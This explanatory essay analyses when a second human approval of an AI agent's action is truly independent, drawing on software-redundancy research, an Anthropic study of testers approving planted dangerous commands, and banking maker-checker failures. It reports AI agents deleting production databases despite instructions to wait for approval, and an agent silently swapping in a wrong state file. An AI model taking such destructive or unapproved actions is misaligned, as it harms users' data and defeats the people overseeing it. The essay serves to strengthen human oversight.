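# When a second human approval of an AI action is independent

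## What is a second approval, and in what ways can it be independent?

A second-approval rule requires two people to each approve an action before it goes ahead. Banks use such rules for payments and hospitals for some dangerous drugs, and organisations that use AI systems have begun to apply them to actions those systems propose. The second approval is useful only if the second person would sometimes reject an action that the first approved. This depends on how independent the two people are of each other, and "independent" has several meanings.

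### Agents and their requests

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that can act as well as write. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partner agencies, lists tools, outside data sources, a memory and a way of planning as the parts that surround the model. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. An AI action is a step the agent proposes to take in the world, such as running a command, sending a payment or changing code.

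Organisations differ in how many of these actions they require a person to approve. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital industries, describes a range. At one end, a person approves every action. In the middle, a person approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the other end, the agent works alone and somebody may audit it afterwards.

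When a step needs permission, software pauses the agent and shows a person a request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these runtime permission requests. The requests tend to contain little information. In the confirmation feature for agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the person sees the name of the function the agent would call and the values it would pass, then answers yes or no. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line.

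Take a company that keeps its customers' accounts in a production database, meaning the live one that its website depends on. Over the years developers have left test accounts in it, and an engineer asks an agent to clear them out. The agent looks through the tables, finds that the test accounts have no login date, and asks to run this:

`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login IS NULL;`

The command would delete every account whose last-login field is empty. The explanation beside it is that accounts nobody has ever used are safe to remove. The engineer expects it to delete about 300 test accounts. She reads the command and the explanation, finds them sensible and approves. But two years ago the company bought a smaller rival and copied its 4,000 customers into the same table without their login dates. The command would delete them too, and nothing on the screen shows this.

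### The second yes

Suppose the company also has a rule that one person alone cannot change production data through an agent. The engineer is then the first approver and a colleague is the second, and the software holds the command until both have agreed. If the colleague refuses, the 4,000 customers keep their accounts. If the engineer had refused, the command would have been stopped whatever the colleague thought. So a second approval can prevent harm only on the bad actions that the first approver missed. Those are likely to be harder to spot than bad actions in general, because the first approver has already removed the obvious ones.

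Commercial software offers similar rules. The payments company Stripe describes its version in an instructions page, *Set up two-party approvals*. When an action such as a refund triggers a rule, Stripe interrupts the action and creates a request, which a designated reviewer approves or denies. Requests expire if nobody approves them within 14 days, and users cannot approve their own. Stripe turns these rules on by default for refunds, payouts and several other actions when they come from an AI agent's credentials.

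*ADR-172* (2026), from the software firm Netresearch, explains a similar rule for the firm's agent add-on to the web-publishing system TYPO3. A setting, off by default, stops the person who started an agent's run from approving its actions, even if they are an administrator. They may still deny their own run, since a denial executes nothing. The firm notes that without the setting, the software "records that somebody approved, without recording that anybody else looked".

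In both designs, it matters who counts as a party. Stripe requires the approver to differ from the requester, and treats an agent as an actor separate from the account's administrator. On an account with a single team member, the agent can make the request and the only human can approve it, which satisfies a "two-party" rule with one person. The agent's proposal doesn't count as a first approval, so a second approval requires two humans in addition to the agent.

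A second approval also requires software that blocks the action until the second person approves. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with data on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025). IMDA advises organisations to enforce approval through system controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

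### One family of rules, two purposes

Dual control is the broadest name for rules that prevent one person from completing an action alone. In the banking version, called maker-checker, one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) approves it. The four-eyes principle is the general requirement that two people examine a decision before it takes effect. Security specialists tend to say "dual authorization" or "two-person control", and Open Measure's *Dual Authorization (Dictionary Entry)* gives "four-eyes principle" as another form of the term "dual authorization".

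People adopt these rules to catch honest mistakes or to prevent misconduct, and the rules' names don't show which. The glossary entry *dual authorization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires at least two authorised people, each able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized" procedures. An incorrect procedure may be an honest mistake, like the engineer's, while an unauthorised one may be misconduct, where somebody knows the action is wrong and wants it to happen anyway. NIST's catalogue of security controls focuses more on misconduct. Its entry on dual authorization, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, gives insider threats as the reason for the rule and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. The entry on separation of duties, reprinted in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, likewise targets "malevolent activity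 without collusion".

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who tells a software-update agent to apply a security patch on every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it, but this doesn't help if the insider is the reviewer. Protection against misconduct requires a second person who is not part of the scheme and whom the first person did not choose and cannot pressure. That person provides some protection even by closely examining only one request in five, provided the dishonest colleague cannot predict which one.

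This kind of deterrence does not prevent mistakes. The engineer with the database thought the command was right, so she was not weighing her chances of getting caught. An honest colleague from another department, with no tie to her, can read the same line and draw the same wrong inference. To catch her mistake, he has to know something she did not, find it out, or think the matter through afresh. Rotating the duty does little to help if each colleague reads the same line. Information from another source also helps against fraud, because a dishonest requester may write the explanation that the second approver reads.

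### Four kinds of independence

The least demanding kind of independence is that the second approver is a different person from the first. Software can check this fairly easily, and GitHub, the code-hosting service, also restricts who may approve an agent's work. But the software compares accounts rather than people, so one person with two logins can give both approvals. It also can't distinguish between people who share a login, which Netresearch mentions happens in some installations.

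Different evidence means that the second approver has information about the action that the first did not rely on. The colleague might count the rows that the command would delete, or read twenty of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and a second approver who reads only that line will not learn what the code does either. Different evidence can be hard to get because, as Salerno and colleagues found, practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can directly observe and review, and two approvers with the same tool will usually observe the same things.

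Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online data courses, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how this gap led to the loss of its database in February 2026. His agent had duplicated existing infrastructure because of a setup error, and he asked it to delete the duplicates. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in a record called the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. That looked logical to Grigorev, and he did not stop it. He had not noticed that the agent had swapped in an older state file, from his previous computer, that listed the real platform. Two and a half years of course submissions disappeared along with the automatic snapshots, and Amazon took a day to restore the data from a copy Grigorev could not see. A colleague shown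 the same command and reasoning would probably have agreed too, but one who opened the state file would have had grounds to refuse.

A third way to be independent is to form a judgment without knowing the other approver's verdict. Such a check is blind, while a check by someone who already knows the verdict is primed. If a system forwards a request to the second approver only after the first has agreed, the second can infer that agreement from receiving the request. To keep the check blind, the company would have to send the request to both people at once, or send the colleague some requests that the engineer had refused.

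Finally, freedom to refuse means that the second approver can say no, that the refusal will stand, and that refusing is about as easy as approving. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's commentary on a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists authority, competence, independence, time and information as what a reviewer needs. It concerns automated decisions about individuals, but the list also applies here. The firm also warns that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. The same imbalance is familiar between colleagues, since approving takes one click but refusing takes a conversation.

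An approval can have the first of these qualities and none of the others. Suppose the engineer leads the team and the colleague joined it in the spring. She posts a link in the team's chat, says she has checked the command and the release is waiting for it, and asks him to approve. He opens the link, already knowing her verdict, and finds the same command and explanation that she saw. To refuse, he would have to tell his team leader in front of everyone that she had overlooked something, and he has no specific mistake to cite. He approves, and 4,000 customers lose their accounts even though the company has followed its rule and the log shows two names and two times.

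Of the missing qualities, different evidence is probably the most useful against honest mistakes in a case like this one. Anyone who saw a count of 4,300 rows, where the engineer expected 300, would very likely have stopped the command. A blind decision would have helped only if the colleague happened to remember the acquisition, and freedom to refuse would have helped only once he had a doubt. If the engineer had wanted to delete those rows for her own reasons, her rank over the colleague would have been the more serious weakness.

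### Why the question matters now

Agents can act faster than people can follow. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all its backups at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. A person can intervene at that speed only if the software makes the agent wait for approval. But an agent that waits before every action produces more requests than people will read.

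Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers using the company's coding agent faced dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day and approved 97% of them. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the percentage alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. When Anthropic had dangerous commands planted among the prompts, paid testers approved most of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users give up on approving actions altogether. Of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses, 80 involved automatic approval, and the paper says users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts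 in a session.

In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace the prompts, for most individual and team users, with an automated check on each action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly want a human to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as deleting critical records. Human approval is thus becoming less common for routine commands, but it remains the common safeguard for the few actions where an error would do the most harm.

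DLA Piper suggests that high-stakes decisions may call for the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve a decision. EU law requires a version of this for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission summarises it, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions based on such identification. Some law-enforcement and border-control uses are exempt. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The text, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires that two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" the match. An explanatory recital, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, allows one of them to be the person operating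 the system. The law therefore requires two different people, and its mention of authority partly supports their freedom to refuse. "Separately" is less clear. It could mean that they use separate evidence, that neither knows the other's verdict, or only that each person clicks separately.

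## How much does a second check add when both people tend to miss the same things?

Suppose the engineer with the database command and the colleague who approves after her are equally good checkers. Working alone, each would stop 70% of the bad actions that reached them (their catch rate) and miss the other 30% (their miss rate). The colleague's catch rate doesn't determine how many of the engineer's misses he will stop. He might stop 70% of them, nearly all of them, or none. The company needs to know his conditional catch rate, which is the share of bad actions missed by the first approver that the second one stops.

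*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the favourable case, in which the two people are completely independent. If each misses 30% of errors, 9% get past both and the pair catches 91%. Cymek adds that people who repeat each other's checks are rarely that independent, which makes the real gain hard to judge.

### The joint miss rate

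Doctors face the same problem when they give a patient two tests for one disease. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the share of sick patients whom both tests miss as the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the misses go together. If we rescale the covariance into a correlation coefficient, r, the formula for two approvers is:

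joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + r·√( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the first and second approver. The joint miss rate is the share of bad actions that both approve, and which therefore go ahead. When r is 0, the two people miss the same action only as often as expected by chance, and when r is 1, they miss exactly the same actions.

For two people who each miss 30%, the square root comes to 0.21. With r = 0, the joint miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With r = 0.5, it is 9% plus half of 21%, or 19.5%. Out of 200 bad actions, the engineer misses 60 either way. Her colleague stops 42 of those 60 when r = 0 but only 21 when r = 0.5, so his conditional catch rate falls from 70% to 35%. He would still stop 140 of the 200 if he saw them all, but at the higher correlation more of those 140 are actions she would have stopped anyway.

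When the two checkers have equal miss rates, the conditional catch rate is the ordinary catch rate multiplied by (1 − r). This simplified formula is very inaccurate when one checker is much better than the other.

### Why agreement is a poor guide

The formula requires the two approvals to be independent given whether the action is bad. Among the bad actions, then, knowing the engineer's verdict should not help anyone guess her colleague's. How often the two disagree overall doesn't measure this, because two good checkers should usually agree. They are looking at the same actions, most of which are fine, and both are trying to tell whether each one is bad. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes even this conditional independence as a strong assumption to make about two medical tests.

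Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are bad, and each approver misses 30% of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. If their verdicts are independent in the sense just given, they agree on 8,985 requests (89.9%), and 18 bad actions go ahead. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 9,027 requests (90.3%), and 39 bad actions go ahead. A manager who watched the agreement rate would probably not be concerned by such a small change.

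Information theory has a measure for this kind of dependence. The conditional mutual information between two verdicts is the average amount, in bits, that one verdict reveals about the other to somebody who already knows whether the action was bad:

I(V₁; V₂ | B) = Σ p(v₁, v₂, b) · log₂ [ p(v₁, v₂ | b) / ( p(v₁ | b) · p(v₂ | b) ) ]

V₁ and V₂ are the verdicts, B is whether the action is bad, and the sum runs over every combination of the three. The result is zero exactly when the verdicts are independent given B. It does not show the direction of the dependence, so two approvers who each tend to catch what the other misses can score as high as two who tend to miss the same things. The conditional catch rate distinguishes these cases and is easier to explain to a manager.

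### Some errors are harder for everyone

Two people who have never met can still miss the same things. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved a version of this about computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately, so that when one program failed the others would outvote it. They hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, on average, such programs do not fail independently if some inputs are harder to handle than others.

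The argument also applies to approvers. Suppose half of all bad actions are obvious, and anyone on the staff would miss them 5% of the time. The other half are subtle, and anyone would miss them 55% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%. Suppose too that, for any particular action, the engineer's verdict has no bearing on her colleague's. Then both miss an obvious action 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and a subtle one 30.25% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). Across all bad actions, both miss 15.25%, well above the 9% you would get by multiplying their average miss rates (0.30 × 0.30).

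The reason is that the engineer's approval changes the mix of bad actions her colleague sees. She misses 30 out of every 100 bad actions, and 27 or 28 of those 30 are subtle. Her colleague catches 70% of bad actions in general but only 49% of the ones she misses, because almost all of them are the kind he is bad at catching.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) state the general result that the joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across cases. In the example, the variance is 0.0625, so the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. Because a variance can't be negative, two checkers of the same kind can never do better than independence in this model. They can equal it only if every bad action is equally hard to spot, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The loss of reliability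 can be large even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a majority vote needs 17 separately written programs to be as reliable as five would be if their failures were independent.

The database command is one of the subtle actions, since nothing on the screen indicates the 4,000 extra customers. Anything that passes between the two approvers, such as a verdict or pressure from a senior colleague, can increase the correlation between their mistakes.

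Breast screening gives some idea of how large this effect is among people. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared eight radiologists reading alone with the 28 pairs they could form. A single reader found 63.9% of the cancers on average. If their misses were independent, a pair would find about 87%, but pairs who settled their differences by discussion found 68.6%. The second reader thus added only about 13% of the cancers that the first had missed. This probably overstates the problem for approvals, because some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the images, and a discussion can discard a correct finding, which happened once.

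### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set, so that a shared test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been run on several million.

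Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. The table of failures shared between the two universities shows that one Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and that an Irvine program failed on all of the same cases despite being right on 99.9% of the million.

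Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent on paper, but they can differ in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and the specification does not seem to have caused them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about programmers who share training or have read the same reference material, and two engineers on one team usually have both in common.

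About half of the faults turned up in two or more programs. Among several possible explanations, Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the misconceptions many people share. A competent first approver would filter bad actions in the same way before the second approver sees them.

Defenders of the technique objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had already been cautious about generalizing the result. It came from one fairly short program, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that when Knight and Leveson combined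 the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were worse than some single programs. Correlated misses therefore shrink the gain from a second check, usually without eliminating it, and the average gain is a poor guide to the gain from any particular pair.

### Checking by a different method

The result that two checkers can't beat independence holds only if both find the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that condition. If the two teams work by different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative, so two different methods could, at least in theory, fail together less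 often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, the engineer misses 5% of the obvious actions and 55% of the subtle ones. Suppose the second approver uses a method with the opposite weakness, missing 55% of the obvious actions and 5% of the subtle ones. His average miss rate is still 30%, but the joint miss rate in each group is now 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.75%. The second approver therefore stops 91% of what the engineer missed.

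Real methods are rarely such perfect opposites. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the idea to people looking for faults in railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained one group of computer science students to find faults by reading the code and another by running tests. Each student then examined two programs, each containing eight faults that the psychologists had copied from real signalling work. After exclusions, 27 readers and 36 testers remained.

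In the second program the two groups often had trouble with different faults. One fault escaped 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From these rates Littlewood and colleagues calculated what a pair would miss:

| Pair checking the second program | Faults both would miss | If misses were independent | Share of the first reader's misses that the second person catches |
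|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 25.3% | 19.4% | 43% |
| A reader and a tester | 17.9% | 21.7% | 59% |

A tester is a better partner for a reader than another reader is, even though testers missed 49% of the faults on average and readers missed 44%. A company that chose its second approver by individual skill alone would have picked another reader and caught fewer faults.

The evidence is partly weak. The students worked alone, so the results for pairs are calculated on the assumption that two people examining the same fault do not influence each other. Eight faults is also a small sample. In the first program, a reader and a tester together would have missed 19.9% of the faults, slightly more than the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two readers would have missed 23.5%. A different method can therefore be worth adding even when its misses are slightly correlated with those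 of the first.

For the database command, counting the rows is a different method from reading the line. But if the command deleted the wrong 300 accounts, a count would not reveal the mistake, while a careful reader might catch it.

### What 1,053 testers caught

We can't calculate a miss rate from approval records of ordinary work, because nobody knows which of the approved actions were bad. This limitation applies to both the 97% approval rate for prompts and the 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

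In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier, an AI check that blocks actions it judges to be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

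The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These catch rates are so low that two testers would together miss more than they catch, even if their misses were uncorrelated. In that case, the chance that both miss is the product of their miss rates, so two people who each catch 13.6% would together catch about 25%. Late in a session, when each catches 5%, they would together catch about 10%.

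Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

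Suppose the classifier goes first and a person then reviews whatever it allowed. Of the 116 dangerous commands that get past the classifier, the person stops 6, or 5.2%. If the misses were independent, the person would have stopped 13.6% of them, or about 16, so more than 60% of the expected benefit is lost.

Yet the correlation coefficient for this table is only about 0.09, which is misleadingly low because the two miss rates are so far apart. The testers missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116, so most of the testers' misses could not have been shared. Even if the testers had approved all 116, the coefficient would have reached only 0.14. On its own, the coefficient would suggest that the two checks are almost independent, and the shortcut from earlier in this section would give a loss of 9%. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that the accuracy of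 two medical tests similarly limits how large the covariance between them can be. Eckhardt and Lee also had doubts about using one coefficient for all the dependence between programs, because the chance of a shared failure varies with the input.

The order of the checks also matters, even though the correlation coefficient is the same either way. If the person goes first and the classifier second, the classifier blocks 800 of the 910 commands the person approved, or 88%, which is close to its overall rate of 89%. A small correlation therefore does the most harm when a weak check follows a strong one.

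This table can't give a value of r for two human approvers, because one of the two checkers was a machine. Six is also a small count, so although the 95% confidence interval for the conditional catch rate (roughly 2% to 11%) lies below 13.6%, the size of the loss is uncertain. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own company's database. An organisation that wants figures for its own approvers has to plant its own test items.

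### What a second veto costs

If either approver can refuse an action, adding a second approver adds false alarms as well as catches. Two people who each wrongly refuse 5% of acceptable actions, independently, will together refuse 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which concerns tests for a disease of sheep, gives the general formula for combining two tests when one positive result is enough. The formula has a separate covariance for false alarms, and a positive correlation lowers the combined false-alarm rate. If the two approvers tend to wrongly refuse the same actions, with a correlation of 0.5, together they refuse only about 7.4% of acceptable actions.

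Of the 10,000 requests described earlier, 9,800 were acceptable, and a second approver with independent false alarms would wrongly refuse about 465 of those that the first had approved. If the two approvers' misses are also independent, the second stops 42 bad actions that the first missed, so there are about 11 wrong refusals for each bad action stopped. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second stops 21, and the ratio doubles to about 22.

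*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening mammograms, each read by two radiologists who did not share their findings. The second radiologist added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found, but also called back 530 more women who did not have cancer. Of the women the first radiologist called back, 21% had cancer, compared with 13% of those whom only the second called back.

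## What have banks learned from requiring a maker and a checker?

Banks required two people to approve payments long before AI agents existed, and their payment software now enforces the rule. When a payment goes badly wrong, a court or a newspaper sometimes establishes what each approver saw and believed. These accounts help explain why several people can check a payment and all miss the same mistake.

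### From entry to release

Suppose a clerk is paying a supplier's invoice for $4,800. As the maker, the clerk enters the supplier's account number and the amount into the payment system, which saves the entry without sending any money. A second user, the checker, then opens the entry from a queue and approves or rejects it. If the checker approves it, the system releases the payment and logs both users and the times. DNB, the Dutch central bank, sets out a similar procedure for changes to reference data in the euro area's payment systems. The first user's change stays in a list with the status "Awaiting for Approval" until a second user approves it.

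Bank supervisors expect such arrangements. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, tells its examiners in *Wire Transfers* (2024) to consider whether a bank's policies cover who can initiate and approve transfers, and the amounts staff may approve. According to ComplianceOnline's summary, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Guidelines on Risk Management Practices* (2006) say that no single employee should have permission to control a whole transaction. The European Central Bank's *U2A and A2A roles in the ECMS* (2023) requires institutions that use four-eyes administration in its collateral management system to have at least two administrators from the start. The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions on Cyber Resilience and Digital Payment Security Controls* (2024) require non-bank payment operators to log who initiated each action and keep the logs for at least five years.

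Software can enforce much of this if it is configured correctly. It can refuse an approval from the account that made the entry and block a junior checker from approving a large payment. First Citizens' *Dual Approval*, an American bank's guide for business customers, describes two settings that let a transaction through without a second person. "Approve Own" lets people approve their own transactions, and "Auto Approve" moves a transaction from entered to approved as soon as a user creates it. A company that wants dual approval for everyone has to remove both settings from every user. Citi tells its business customers that the two people need separate logins.

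Even a correctly configured system doesn't detect whether the checker has looked at the invoice. If the clerk mistakenly types $48,000 instead of $4,800, the checker's screen shows only the typed amount, which looks like an ordinary payment. The OCC's *Internal Control*, a handbook from the US supervisor of national banks, warns that well-trained staff can still become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused". But even an alert checker who reads every field will miss this mistake unless he compares the screen with the invoice, and the log will look the same whether he does or not.

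Some software tries to make the checker compare the entry with the source document. Oracle's *Multi Level Approval*, instructions for cancelling a bank guarantee, describes a system that requires the checker to type some of a request's critical values before it opens the transaction, unless the request arrived online. If the typed values differ from those in the system, it shows an error. This will catch an extra zero if the checker takes the figures from the invoice, but not if he asks the clerk for them, and the system cannot detect which he did.

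This practice, called re-keying, also tests only whether the maker copied the request correctly, and a payment can go wrong even when every figure is right.

The arrangement also changes when an AI agent fills in the payment form. A human maker has at least handled the invoice while typing. If the agent reads the invoice instead, two people could approve its entry without either having seen the original, even though the company now has one more approver than the bank did.

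### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. It meant to send the lenders only interest but accidentally sent them the entire outstanding loan as well. The fullest account comes from Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit repeated most of his findings in *In re Citibank* (2022).

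Five of the lenders, all managed by one firm, were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon had to pay those five the interest they had earned, and for convenience it decided to pay the other lenders' interest at the same time. The interest came to $7.8 million, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). No lender was supposed to receive any principal (the borrowed money itself), which Revlon did not have to repay until 2023.

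Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, which would trigger the interest payments to all the lenders. The staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" that would keep the money inside the bank.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the payment. The maker, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, entered it. The checker, a Wipro team manager who had assigned him the job, reviewed it. A senior manager at Citibank in Delaware gave the final approval.

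By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, but he filled in only the first. According to the software's manual, all three were necessary, but he, the checker and the senior manager all believed PRINCIPAL alone was enough. The checker emailed the senior manager that the principal was set to wash, and the senior manager replied that it looked good. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. Because they wanted the interest to leave the bank and the warning didn't include an amount, it gave them no reason to stop.

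Citibank sent the lenders more than $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, and discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi's botched $500M payment*. Others refused to return the money. Revlon's finances were so poor that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, and these lenders had just received full repayment three years early.

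In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it. He relied on a New York rule that can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the appeals court set his judgment aside because the lenders had notice and the debt was not yet due. Bloomberg News' *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* reports that all ten remaining creditors agreed that December to return the $504 million they still held. It took Citibank more than two years to get the money back.

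The three approvals at Citibank rested on the same mistaken belief about one screen. Anyone who held that belief would have approved the payment however carefully they read it, so a fourth approver who shared it would not have helped. Three checkers who each miss 30% of bad payments independently would all miss a given one only 2.7% of the time, but the errors at Citibank were not independent. The same kind of failure occurred in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where programmers who worked separately made the same mistakes in geometry.

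Hiding the earlier verdicts would not have helped much either. If Citibank had asked all three people to set up the payment without seeing one another's work, each would presumably have filled in PRINCIPAL and left the other two fields alone, and the matching versions would have looked reassuring. Re-keying would probably have failed too, since the amounts and the wash account number were not the problem.

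Someone who had recently read the manual might have caught the mistake, and so might someone who could see the total about to leave the bank. Revlon had sent Citibank only the $7.8 million needed to cover the interest. An outgoing total of about $900 million next to that figure would have been hard to overlook, even for someone who knew nothing about Flexcube's fields.

### The $81 trillion credit

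Less than four years later, in April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, made a much larger mistake but lost no money. It credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The error became public the following February through a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

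In mid-March, screening for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions, totaling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning.

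A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the payment posted. Citigroup reversed the payment several hours later. The entry was between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts, and the bank said its controls would have stopped any money from leaving.

The report shows that the second and third employees were looking at different things, but it gives no evidence that the third was more alert. The second was checking an instruction as it went through an unfamiliar system, while the third was looking at balances, which showed what the instruction had done. Somebody who knows roughly what a balance should be can see that it is wrong without knowing which payment caused it, who entered it or how the backup screen works. The third employee also had no earlier approval of that balance to rely on, though it's impossible to know how much this mattered.

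Re-keying would very likely have caught this mistake. A checker who typed $280 from the original request would have got an error, because the system held a different number. An upper limit on the amount would have stopped the payment without a second person. Several people approved an absurd payment in both Citi incidents, but the two failures were different. Staff at the backup screen could have found the error by comparing the entry with the request, while in the Revlon case they had to know what the entry would do.

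The third employee's method has two weaknesses. It caught an $81 trillion error, but a mistaken entry of $2,800 might never have made the balances look odd to anyone. The employee also found the error only after the payment had posted. That was early enough to correct an entry in the bank's own books, but the staff who sent the Revlon payment found their mistake within a day, and getting the money back still took two years. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues guidance to enhance banks' operational controls in payments* lists stronger detection and segregation of duties among the improvements that Singapore's supervisor wanted from banks, and banks need both.

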